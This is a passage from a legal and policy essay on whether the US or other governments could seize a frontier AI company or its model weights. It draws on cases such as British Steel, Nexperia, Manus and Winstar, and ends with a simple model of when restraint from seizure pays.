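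A total like this doesn't show how common violations are, but a Justice Department review gives a rate for New Jersey. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the review found 52 violations across 547 cases since December 2025, or about one for every ten or eleven cases. Reason (2026) reports 72 violated orders in the state over roughly the same period. Either way, officials in New Jersey seem to have followed most orders, though one of the violations in the review was a deportation that a judge had forbidden.

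The government denies that it defies the courts. A White House spokeswoman told the AP that the administration would "continue to comply with lawful court rulings" and that higher courts had overturned unlawful ones. Its lawyers usually dispute what an order meant or say that the government's conduct fell outside it. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both. But a party normally has to obey an order until a higher court suspends it, so winning on appeal does not excuse the earlier disobedience.

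Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In other cases they obeyed without such a fight. A July order of the D.C. Circuit (2026) records that the government complied with a district court's order after the appeals court refused to suspend it temporarily. The government also reportedly obeyed Lin's injunction for Anthropic.

Larkfield could expect better treatment than a detainee. It could pay lawyers to check that officials complied with a ruling, and its investors and customers would notice if they ignored it. It should worry more about officials who obey an order in form only. In 2025 Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster relief money conditional on states' help with immigration enforcement. Thanawala reports that the department kept the condition on some grants but said it would apply only if a higher court overrode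 the injunction. Smith called this "ham-handed" and said the department was trying to bully the states. Officials ordered to return Larkfield's data centre could similarly attach a new condition to its security clearance, and the company would need another hearing to remove it.

Judges can push back when officials disobey their orders. Just Security describes how Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, drew attention to the number of violated orders and called senior officials to testify about them. Judges can also hold officials in contempt, which can lead to fines or jail. But the marshals who would make an arrest work for the Justice Department, and a president can pardon criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017. If a president were determined to keep Larkfield's weights, a judge could make that embarrassing and risky for the president's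 subordinates but might not be able to stop it.

### Law and politics in an emergency

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that law barely constrains a president in an emergency. In their view, Congress and the courts know less than the executive and move more slowly, so in a crisis Congress hands over broad powers and judges interpret vague statutes in the president's favour until the danger has passed. They think politics still restrains presidents, who need public support and have to persuade people that they are using their power for good reasons.

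The AIG case fits this account well. The government acted within a day, a judge ruled the terms unlawful almost seven years later, and an appeals court then threw out his finding. The D.C. Circuit's unwillingness to interfere with the Pentagon during a war also fits.

Their critics reply that law and politics are hard to separate. In *Law and the President* (2012), the law professor Richard Pildes argues that following the law helps a president earn the trust that Posner and Vermeule say he needs, and that breaking it loses him support among officials, members of Congress and the public. In *The Goldilocks Executive* (2012), Saikrishna Prakash and Michael Ramsey point out that presidents still depend heavily on Congress, including for money. In their view, the executive has a good deal of power, but law still limits it in important ways.

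The critics' best example is Truman's seizure of the steel mills. He commanded the army, and the Supreme Court had no means of retaking a mill, but he returned the mills on the day the Court ruled against him.

Posner and Vermeule could answer that Truman was too weak politically to defy the Court. Gallup had put his approval at 22% in February 1952, he had announced in March that he would not run again, and some members of Congress wanted to impeach him. After a direct attack, a popular president might have kept the steel mills despite the ruling, or the justices might have been too frightened to rule against him.

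That answer explains why Truman could not defy the Court, but not why he kept the mills until it ruled. He had held them through nearly eight weeks of criticism, and he was about as unpopular on 1 June as on 2 June, when the ruling came. The ruling may have worked by making the seizure politically impossible to continue, but even then the law decided the outcome, much as Pildes would expect. The case is weaker evidence about whether a government would obey a court after a sudden attack, when the country thinks its survival is at stake.

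Anyone could also see that Truman had obeyed, because the companies were back in charge and the workers were on strike outside the gates. But a president who had lost a case over Larkfield's weights could announce that officials had deleted them and secretly keep a copy. Neither a judge nor the voters could punish him unless someone revealed the copy, and by then he might already have used the model for what he wanted.

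## Recent takeovers of companies in Britain, the Netherlands and China

Britain, the Netherlands and China have each recently taken control of a company against its owner's wishes, or done something close to it, and each used a different legal route. Recent American examples are harder to find, because Truman's seizure happened more than 70 years ago and the newer cases mostly concern rescues, contracts and blacklists.

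### British Steel

In spring 2025 Jingye, the Chinese group that had owned British Steel since 2020, moved to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which it said were no longer financially viable. They were the last blast furnaces in Britain, and a furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart. Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April. Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act* (2025) dates every stage of the emergency bill, from introduction to royal assent, to that day. According to the Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad*, Parliament did not amend the five-page bill.

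The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* let the business secretary order a steel company to keep using particular equipment. If the company disobeyed, or he thought it might, he could do anything with the equipment that the company could do. He could also enter the site by force, hire staff and appoint company officers. Managers who ignored an order without a reasonable excuse risked two years in prison. The government could charge its costs to the company and was allowed, but not required, to pay compensation.

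Jingye kept its shares. A minister told the House of Lords that the bill was "not about nationalisation" and that the government had preferred to leave the more complex questions of property rights and public ownership out of an emergency sitting, according to Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Take Note* (2025). British Steel then kept running on public money, which covered about £370 million of raw materials, wages and other working capital, according to a ministerial answer on UK Parliament's website.

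After talks with Jingye failed, the government introduced a second bill in May 2026 that would let ministers transfer a steel company's shares or property to the state if they thought the public interest required it. Senedd Cymru's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026), a clause-by-clause account for the Welsh parliament, shows that the drafters anticipated many ways an owner might resist. A transfer would take effect even if a contract forbade it. Ministers could stop suppliers and lenders from using clauses that let them end their contracts when a company changes owner. They could also take assets that the owner had moved to a sister company, and ask a court for an order against earlier deals that had harmed the business.

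The House of Lords added some limits on the powers. Ministers had to consider the likely cost before using them, and EUROMETAL's *UK nationalisation bill heads for final Commons consideration* reports that ministers would need the approval of both Houses to extend them beyond two years.

The bill became law on 15 July, according to UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), and the government used it the next day to take British Steel's property. Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026) records a minister apologising to the Commons because the regulations had come into force before Parliament saw them. He said the transfer had to happen outside working hours. He added that an independent valuer would decide the compensation, which "could be nil".

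Jingye calls the takeover an "unlawful expropriation" and has opened consultations under an investment treaty, according to EUROMETAL's *Jingye vows legal action, seeks “full recovery”* (2026). It says it had returned the company to profit within a year of buying it, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Ministers had no power to take ownership in 2025, so Jingye remained the owner for another 15 months and could negotiate. But a government with a Commons majority can usually pass the Act it needs, and British courts cannot strike it down. A British prime minister in Truman's position could therefore have legalised the seizure of the steel mills over a weekend.

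### Northern Rock and the European standard of compensation

If the valuer awards Jingye nothing, it will have lost its British company without payment, as Northern Rock's shareholders did. In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in the north of England, queued to withdraw their savings, and the Bank of England kept the bank open with emergency loans. The government could not find a private buyer on terms it would accept, so in February 2008 Parliament passed a nationalisation Act in three days and the Treasury took all the shares.

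The Act required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its financial support and would offer no more. Without that support the bank would have collapsed, so he valued the shares at nothing. The shareholders argued that Northern Rock had more assets than debts, and that the state, which was charging interest on its loans, would end up with the profit. The High Court and the Court of Appeal ruled against them in 2009. In *Grainger v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed their complaint as "manifestly ill-founded". It accepted that paying shareholders for value created by public money would have encouraged other banks to count on a rescue.

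Judge Wheeler reasoned in much the same way about AIG, but he relied on evidence of what would have happened to the company, whereas Parliament wrote the conclusion into the valuer's instructions. Congress could not safely do that, because the US Supreme Court held in 1893 that judges decide what compensation is just.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, protects property in Article 1 of its first protocol. The article lets a state take possessions "in the public interest" and under conditions laid down by law. It does not mention payment, but the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as requiring compensation. The amount must normally be reasonably related to the property's value, and paying nothing is allowed only in exceptional circumstances. But a state pursuing economic reform or social justice may pay less than the market price,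 and the court accepts its choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

The court worked out much of this standard in cases about the aircraft and shipbuilding companies that Britain nationalised in 1977. The owners of one shipbuilder, Scott Lithgow, complained that the £2.5 million they received did not reflect the company's value, according to Lexploria's *Scotts' of Greenock (Est'd 1711) Ltd and Lithgows Limited v. United Kingdom*. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), the court rejected similar complaints from other owners, even though Parliament had based the payments on share values from more than three years before the transfer, with no allowance for inflation.

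Suppose Larkfield were a British company worth $300 billion, and Parliament passed an Act nationalising it that told the valuer to assume a regulator had already barred its best model from sale. The valuer might put the company at $150 billion, and the shareholders would have to persuade the European Court of Human Rights that the assumption was plainly unreasonable. They would have a better case than Northern Rock's shareholders, because Larkfield's value would not have come from state loans. Even if they won, they would probably receive money rather than the company, since neither that court nor a British judge can cancel the Act.

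### Nexperia

The Dutch government used an existing law to intervene at Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a Cold War law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it in this way before. The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving its assets, technology or operations, or replacing senior managers, without his permission. He said he feared that the company's knowledge and production capacity would leave Europe. The government took no shares under the order, and ordinary production could continue.

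The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, went further. Some of Nexperia's senior managers, with the government's support, had asked it to step in. They said the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he controlled. By 7 October the court had suspended Zhang, appointed a new director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator, so Wingtech could no longer run the company it still owned.

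China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's factory in Dongguan from exporting its products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged and tested about 70% of its chips in Dongguan. Within weeks car manufacturers were running short of chips, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China began to allow some exports again. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days, and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

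But he could not suspend the court's measures, and it was these that had taken control of Nexperia away from Wingtech. They were still in force in August 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). By then Nexperia had split in practice, because its Dutch side had stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese operations. Wingtech reported a loss of 406 million yuan for the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier.

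Wingtech took the dispute to court in China. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber responded by forbidding Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business and ordering it to withdraw certain claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

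The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). If they sold a majority, measures that the court called provisional would have led to a permanent change of ownership. Wingtech's shareholders have already lost heavily, as its share price has fallen by more than 70% this year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

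### Chinese special management shares and Manus

China's constitution also provides for compensation when the state expropriates property, and the Foreign Investment Law of 2019 allows the state to take foreign investments only in special circumstances and at a fair price. Officials seldom need to expropriate a technology company to influence it. The Cairo Review lists other tools they can use, including cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of AI models, state purchasing and control over who gets computing power. It calls the result "state steering" and argues that Beijing has less need for formal seizure than Washington because it already has so much leverage.

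Special management shares are the most visible of these tools. Party leaders endorsed the idea in 2013 for state media companies that were becoming commercial businesses, and officials later extended it to private internet firms. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 a state fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. ByteDance and Alibaba are both among China's leading AI developers.

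ByteDance has said that it needs the state's stake for licences to run its Chinese news and video apps, and that the stake gives the state no influence over TikTok. The stake resembles the American golden share in US Steel on paper, but US Steel's owners could have gone to an independent court if they had thought a veto exceeded the agreement. An owner in China can sue a government agency, but the judges work under the Communist Party's leadership, and the company would still need its licences renewed. The party also has committees inside most large private companies, and no shareholder agreement limits what they may ask for.

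Manus, a start-up whose AI agents carry out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports, tried to leave this system. Its founders set up the company behind it in China in 2022. In summer 2025 they moved the company to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for at least $2 billion. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had told two founders not to leave the country while officials reviewed the sale. The following month Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, reportedly told Meta to reverse the purchase, according to Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* (2026).

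By then Meta had owned Manus for four months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Meta separated the two companies' data and told its staff to stop using Manus, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the business back. In August Manus announced it would operate independently again. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (China Daily, 2026) calls this a rare unwinding of a high-profile technology deal.

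Beijing barred Meta from owning Manus but did not take the company for itself, so nobody could claim payment for an expropriation. Meta had almost no legal recourse in China, because the Foreign Investment Law makes decisions in security reviews final. It might have argued that China had no authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. But Beijing had leverage, since Meta earned more than $18 billion from customers in China in 2024, about nine times the lower estimate of what it paid for Manus, and the founders were within the authorities' reach.

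### What courts and retaliation changed

None of these owners got a court to stop the government. The law came closest to protecting British Steel, because ministers had to return to Parliament if they wanted ownership, but Parliament agreed within about two months. At Northern Rock, the law affected the price but not whether the takeover happened. In the Netherlands, the law divided control between a minister, who could veto decisions, and a court, which could replace the people making them.

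China's export ban helped Wingtech more than its lawyers had, since the Dutch minister suspended his order within seven weeks of the ban. Wingtech still did not get its company back, because a court order also stood against it, and a minister can offer to lift only his own orders in a diplomatic deal. The independence of the Dutch courts, which an owner would normally count as a protection, therefore made Wingtech's loss of control harder to reverse.

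China also objected to the nationalisation of British Steel, but Britain went ahead, probably because China had less leverage in this case. European car factories could not run without the chips from Dongguan, whereas British Steel needed little from China except funding, which Jingye no longer wanted to provide.

British Steel and Northern Rock are imperfect guides to what would happen to a thriving AI company. Both depended on public money when the state took them, and Jingye wanted to close furnaces the government wanted to keep open. Nexperia was profitable and its owner wanted to keep running it, so its case is closer to Larkfield's. But foreign retaliation protects a company only from governments other than its own. If the US government seized Larkfield, no other country would have much reason to impose an export ban on its behalf.

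### How European powers could reach an AI company

Suppose Larkfield employs 120 of its 900 staff at a subsidiary in London and runs its model for European customers in a data centre in the Netherlands. Google DeepMind, a real company owned by the American firm Alphabet, has much more at stake because its headquarters are in London.

The British steel Acts cover only steel companies, but Parliament could copy them for AI. Such an Act could transfer the London subsidiary's shares, offices, computers and contracts to the state, along with any weights stored in Britain. Property abroad would be harder to take. Senedd Cymru's memorandum notes that foreign law may not recognise a compulsory transfer of such property, which is why the steel bill required the old owner to help complete it. British officials could threaten Larkfield's London managers with prison for refusing to cooperate, but could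 not easily force directors in California to hand over a model.

In an emergency, ministers might not need a new Act. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations that requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", but only if the danger is serious and urgent and existing law is inadequate to deal with it. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament hasn't approved them, though ministers can make new ones. Thirty days would again be long enough to copy any model weights held in the country.

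Britain can also control who buys an AI company, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a purchase or unwind a completed one. In November 2022, they used this power to make Nexperia sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, which it had bought the year before. The Act applies when control of a business or asset changes, so it would not help ministers take Larkfield's subsidiary from an owner who had no plans to sell.

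The EU has no power to nationalise a company, because its treaties leave the rules on property ownership to the member states. Its AI Act regulates which models companies may offer in Europe. A member state could act under its own law. The Dutch minister could try an order like the one given to Nexperia to stop Larkfield from moving equipment out of the data centre, although judges might doubt that lawmakers in 1952 meant "goods" to include a model. France, home of the AI developer Mistral, has a broader statute, which since 2023 has let the cabinet requisition any people, property and services needed to counter a threat to the nation's essential activities.

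Larkfield could limit what any of these governments would gain by keeping its weights in the United States and letting European customers reach the model over the internet. That would slow its service and would not suit customers who want their data to stay in Europe. If it kept a copy in the Dutch data centre and officials seized it, Larkfield's best protection might be the American government rather than a European judge. Washington controls exports of the advanced chips that European data centres need, so it could pressure the Netherlands in the same way Beijing did over Nexperia.

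## Whether promises and company structures can bind a government

Before building its next data centre, Larkfield might ask the government to promise never to take over the company. Officials might make that promise sincerely, but it would be worth little if nothing bound their successors to keep it.

### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Suppose Larkfield is worth $2 billion when officials make the promise. They give up little by making it, because there is not much to take, and it may bring investment and jobs. Ten years later the company is worth $300 billion and its model can break into enemy networks. The investors have already spent their money, and keeping the promise now means giving up something the government badly wants. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when it was announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

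Investors can foresee the risk of seizure, so they may invest less at the start or demand a higher return. The government would then do better if it could make a credible commitment, which is a promise others can believe because whoever made it either cannot break it or would lose by breaking it.

### England after 1688

The best-known account of a state solving this problem concerns royal debt. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan year after year. The Crown later cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

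*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that a king who expects to borrow again has some reason to repay, but loses this reason in a major war, when he cares more about surviving than about future loans. Kings also seized their lenders' wealth after finding better lenders, as Edward I did to England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. On this reasoning, Larkfield would be in most danger during a war, or once a rival could supply the army equally well.

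In the revolution of 1688 Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The Crown then needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with money to lend. The king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans, and it voted William enough revenue for his war with France, so he had less reason to default. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders believed the new promises.

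Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, object that the risk premium on British debt, the extra interest lenders charge for the risk of default, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Rates kept moving with wars and political instability. A defender could reply that the Crown was borrowing far more than before, which would normally raise rates. Even so, the new constitution seems to have taken much longer than nine years to make lenders feel safe.

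The United States has more people who can block a seizure than England had, since the House, the Senate, the president and the courts all have a say. But the political scientist David Stasavage argues in *Credible Commitment* that having several veto points is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a government's promises credible. English lenders also had allies in Parliament. If left and right unite against AI companies, as Karp of Palantir predicts, Larkfield may have no allies in either house to block a takeover bill.

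### What an American promise is worth in court

An executive order is the weakest form of promise, because any president can revoke it. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Most orders also state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court.

A statute is harder to undo, but one Congress cannot stop the next from repealing it. Courts have also held that a state cannot bargain away its power to take property. In 1854 Pennsylvania promised a hospital that no street would cross its grounds without its consent. Philadelphia later decided to build a street there, and in *Pennsylvania Hospital v. Philadelphia* (1917) the Supreme Court held that the promise could not stop the city from taking the land if it paid compensation. The Court has not settled whether the same rule applies to federal promises.

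A contract gives the company a claim for money. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996). In the 1980s hundreds of American savings banks failed, and the federal agency that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all, so it persuaded investors and healthier banks to take them over. In return, regulators promised to let the new owners count a paper asset called supervisory goodwill towards their required capital reserves, for as long as 35 years in one case. In 1989 Congress banned the practice. Three of the new owners sued, but regulators had already seized and liquidated two of their banks for falling short of the requirements.

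The Court held by seven votes to two that the government had to pay damages. Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, said the contracts left Congress free to change the law but made the government bear the cost if it did. He compared this to a binding promise that it will rain tomorrow. The speaker cannot control the weather but must pay if the day is dry.

The government had raised two defences that Larkfield would also face. Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, only if its terms are unmistakable. Souter thought the doctrine applied only where an award would in effect exempt the company from the new law, as a tax rebate would. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government does not have to pay when one of its "public and general" acts interferes with its own contract. In a 1925 case, Horowitz recovered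 nothing after the price of silk he had bought from the army fell while a federal rail embargo delayed delivery. Souter refused to apply this doctrine to the savings banks, because the purpose of their contracts was to decide who would pay if the rules changed.

Three other justices agreed with the result but not with Souter's reasoning, so no opinion on these defences had a majority. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in dissent that the ruling turned the government into "just another private party", according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*. Glendale Federal, the one bank that had survived, won about $381 million, but its case lasted until 2004.

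### A promise broken after three years

Suppose the Commerce Department signs a contract with Larkfield in 2027. In exchange for cheap access to Larkfield's models for agencies, the department promises that for ten years the United States will not require the company to give up any shares, and that it will pay for the loss if a later law does so. In 2030 Congress orders every frontier AI company to hand 10% of its stock to a public fund. Larkfield is worth $300 billion, so its shareholders lose $30 billion.

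Larkfield could not use the contract to block the new law, but it could sue for damages. The government would first argue that the department had no authority to make such a promise. That argument could be strong, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to promise unlimited payments that Congress has not funded. In *Winstar*, by contrast, a statute expressly let the agency guarantee buyers against loss. The government would also argue that its law was public and general because it covered the whole industry. Larkfield would answer, as the savings banks did in *Winstar*, that the contract was specifically about the risk of such a change in the law.

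Unmistakability would be a harder problem. Paying Larkfield $30 billion would cancel the effect of the levy, much like a tax rebate, so even under Souter's approach the contract would have to be unmistakably clear. The wording above might be clear enough, but a statement that the department "does not intend to seek equity" would not be. Larkfield should also have the contract name a sum payable to its shareholders, because issuing new shares dilutes them but takes no money out of the company, and the government could argue that Larkfield itself had lost nothing.

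If Larkfield won, the fund would still keep the shares and any votes that came with them. The contract would be most useful if courts treated the levy as a tax, because then the Takings Clause might require no payment. If they treated it as a taking, the shareholders would have a right to the market price even without the contract.

The government might avoid breaking the promise by asking Larkfield to waive it. Intel agreed to exchange its CHIPS Act grants for shares, so it had no broken promise to sue over. A company waiting for permission to release a model might sign a waiver just as readily.

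### Investment treaties

In an investment treaty, each country promises to protect the other's investors. Most of these treaties require compensation for expropriation and let an investor take the host government to international arbitration instead of to its own courts. Jingye has begun this process against Britain over British Steel. These treaties bind governments better than most domestic promises because a change in national law does not cancel them, and a country that withdraws must usually keep protecting existing investments for ten years or more.

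Larkfield could not use an investment treaty against the United States, because these treaties protect foreign investors. Some of its shareholders might be able to, depending on where they come from. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. The American trade agreement with Singapore covers shares and allows arbitration. But the United States has no such agreement with Qatar, or with Japan, the home of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors.

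A Singaporean fund with 2% of Larkfield could claim up to $6 billion if the United States took the company without paying. But arbitrators would not return the company, and the other shareholders would get nothing from the claim. Recent American agreements also exempt measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and officials would probably cite security as their reason for seizing an AI company. As of 2024, the United States had never lost such a case.

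Larkfield might try to qualify as foreign by creating a Singaporean parent company. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), arbitrators let a Lithuanian company sue Ukraine even though Ukrainians owned 99% of it. But American agreements generally let the government deny protection to a shell company that Americans own. Larkfield would also have to restructure early. In 2015, arbitrators threw out a claim against Australia by the tobacco company Philip Morris after finding that the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute.

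### What a company can do for itself

Trusts and control shares protect a company's managers from hostile buyers. They don't legally stop a government, which can take a control share like any other property, and they probably make seizure easier. Porcaro made this argument about Anthropic's two control shares, and it also applies to OpenAI, whose nonprofit appoints the board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California already supervise that nonprofit, and in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to conditions from both before it restructured. Larkfield could make control expensive by giving every share one vote, but then a rival could buy control too.

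Anthropic's public-benefit status makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors for turning down a lucrative government offer. But it helps directors who want to accept a bad offer just as much, because they can say that cooperation serves the public. It does nothing to prevent a forced takeover, and it may reduce what shareholders can claim afterwards.

Keeping a copy of the weights abroad would prevent officials from having the only copy and make it harder for them to shut the model down, but it would not stop them from copying the weights at home. A court could also order Larkfield's directors in California to delete the foreign copy and jail them if they refused. The government could forbid the export in advance. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped that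 rule in May 2025 but could write another. A foreign copy therefore makes a seizure somewhat harder, but it also gives spies a second target, which strengthens the security case for taking the company.

Some companies might instead threaten to leave. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect Senator Sanders's 50% stock tax to drive AI companies offshore. The threat is most believable before a company has built its data centres. Even after a company has moved, a government may still assert control over it, as the AI company Manus found.

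A company can also promise to share its gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers commit to give away a large part of any extreme profits, such as profits above 1% of world output (more than $1 trillion a year). The pledge weakens the argument for seizing a company for its wealth, but not the argument for taking its model for military use. It adds no legal barrier unless someone outside the company can enforce it. If investors think it is binding, they will pay less for the shares, and the government could then buy them more cheaply.

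OpenAI's 2018 charter pledges that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. The pledge was meant to prevent a careless race, but a government with its own AGI project could ask OpenAI to honour it. OpenAI could reply that the project was neither safe nor aligned with its values, and no court is likely to force it to help. The pledge still makes a voluntary merger easier, because staff who resist one would be arguing against their company's stated principles.

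### Whether a small stake buys safety

OpenAI's offer of 5% of its shares is more plausible as protection, because it addresses public anger directly. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state stake of 1%, 2% or 5% could serve as "political insurance", and might cost a company less than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that a stake could also help OpenAI commercially, by signalling to investors that the government will steer contracts towards the company.

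Giving away even a small stake as insurance is worthwhile only if it greatly reduces the risk of a later levy on shares. Suppose Larkfield's owners think there is a 20% chance that Congress will one day take half their shares without paying. Their expected loss is 10% of the company. If they give away 5% now, a later levy would take half of the remaining 95%, so they break even only if the gift cuts the risk to about 10.5%. If the risk was 10% to begin with, the gift would have to eliminate it. This calculation leaves out any extra contracts the stake might bring.

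Unlike an ordinary insurer, the government decides whether the insured loss happens, and nothing would oblige it to count Larkfield's gift against a later levy. Congress could promise by statute to count the gift, but a later Congress could repeal the statute.

Part ownership might restrain officials a little. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit a model's release. If blocking a release cut Larkfield's value by $90 billion, a 5% stake would lose $4.5 billion. A finance ministry might care about that loss, but a president who thought the model could disable the power grid would not.

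Critics reply that the stake would set a precedent. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that once the government starts demanding shares, it has settled the principle, and the parties will fight only over who uses the power and for what. Some evidence already supports this. According to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, the preamble to Sanders's bill cites similar ideas that AI companies had floated, though Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that Altman "was not enthusiastic" about the 50% plan.

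The public might not be satisfied with 5% either. Sanders estimates that his fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. At the same rate of payment, a 5% stake in the same companies would pay each about $100. Those payments would give voters a reason to keep the companies healthy, much as Parliament's lenders had a reason to protect the debt, but voters would also see how much more a stake ten times larger could pay.

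A stake also gives the government legal rights within the company. Even non-voting shareholders in a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records for a proper purpose and can sue its directors. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warn that a president could press a company to serve political goals and call it stewardship of the public's investment. The same pressure would look like interference if the government owned no shares.

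The precedent argument is less persuasive if Congress would have demanded half the shares anyway. Trump's stakes in more than 20 other companies had also set a precedent by the time OpenAI's 5% proposal became public in July 2026, though Altman had first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). A company that wants to calm the public doesn't have to give up shares. CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* reports that Anthropic has floated a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI industry. Larkfield's owners would lose money under that plan too, and Congress could raise the rate later. But Congress can already tax companies, and the plan would give the government no shares and no right to inspect the company's records as an owner.

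## Why a government might choose not to seize

A government that can break its promises may still leave a company alone because it would lose more than it gained from a seizure. Many people who expect AI companies to stay private rely on this argument. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly in oil, mining and manufacturing.

### When restraint pays

Suppose the US government gets a yearly benefit *b* from leaving Larkfield alone, made up of taxes, better models for its agencies and a lead over China. If it seizes the company, it gains *S* at once, mostly from the weights and data centres, net of any compensation. It then gets only *d* a year, because the company works less well under state control. Officials care less about later benefits, valuing next year's at a fraction δ (delta) of this year's.

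Over all future years, leaving the company alone is worth *b* + δ*b* + δ²*b* and so on, which adds up to *b*/(1 − δ). Seizing it is worth *S* + *d*/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays when

*b* − *d* > *S*(1 − δ).

The left side is the yearly loss from a seizure. The right side is the one-off gain, converted into a yearly income.

| Yearly loss (*b* − *d*) | One-off gain (*S*) | δ | *S*(1 − δ) | Better choice |
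|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Leave it alone |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Seize |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Seize |

If one unit is $100 billion, the government in the first row would gain $100 billion by seizing but lose $20 billion a year, a loss it values at $200 billion in total. In the second row, officials care less about the future, so they value the same loss at only $67 billion. In the third row, they care about the future as much as in the first, but the gain from seizing is $300 billion.

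Rapid gains in AI capability affect every term. *S* grows because each new model can do more for whoever holds it. δ may shrink if officials think the next two years will settle a contest with China, or doubt that Larkfield will still be a leading company by then. The yearly loss could rise or fall. It rises if Larkfield would keep improving in private hands but not under the state. If it grew by 5% a year, the total loss in the third row would be about $364 billion, enough to make restraint the better choice. But if AI systems can do the research themselves, a seized company might improve almost as fast as a private one, which would limit the loss.

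The formula compares seizing Larkfield now with never seizing it, but the government can also seize it later. If *S* were $100 billion this year and $130 billion next year, a government with a δ of 0.9 would value next year's gain at $117 billion today. It would do better to wait, and Larkfield could easily mistake the delay for restraint.

### Research on expropriation

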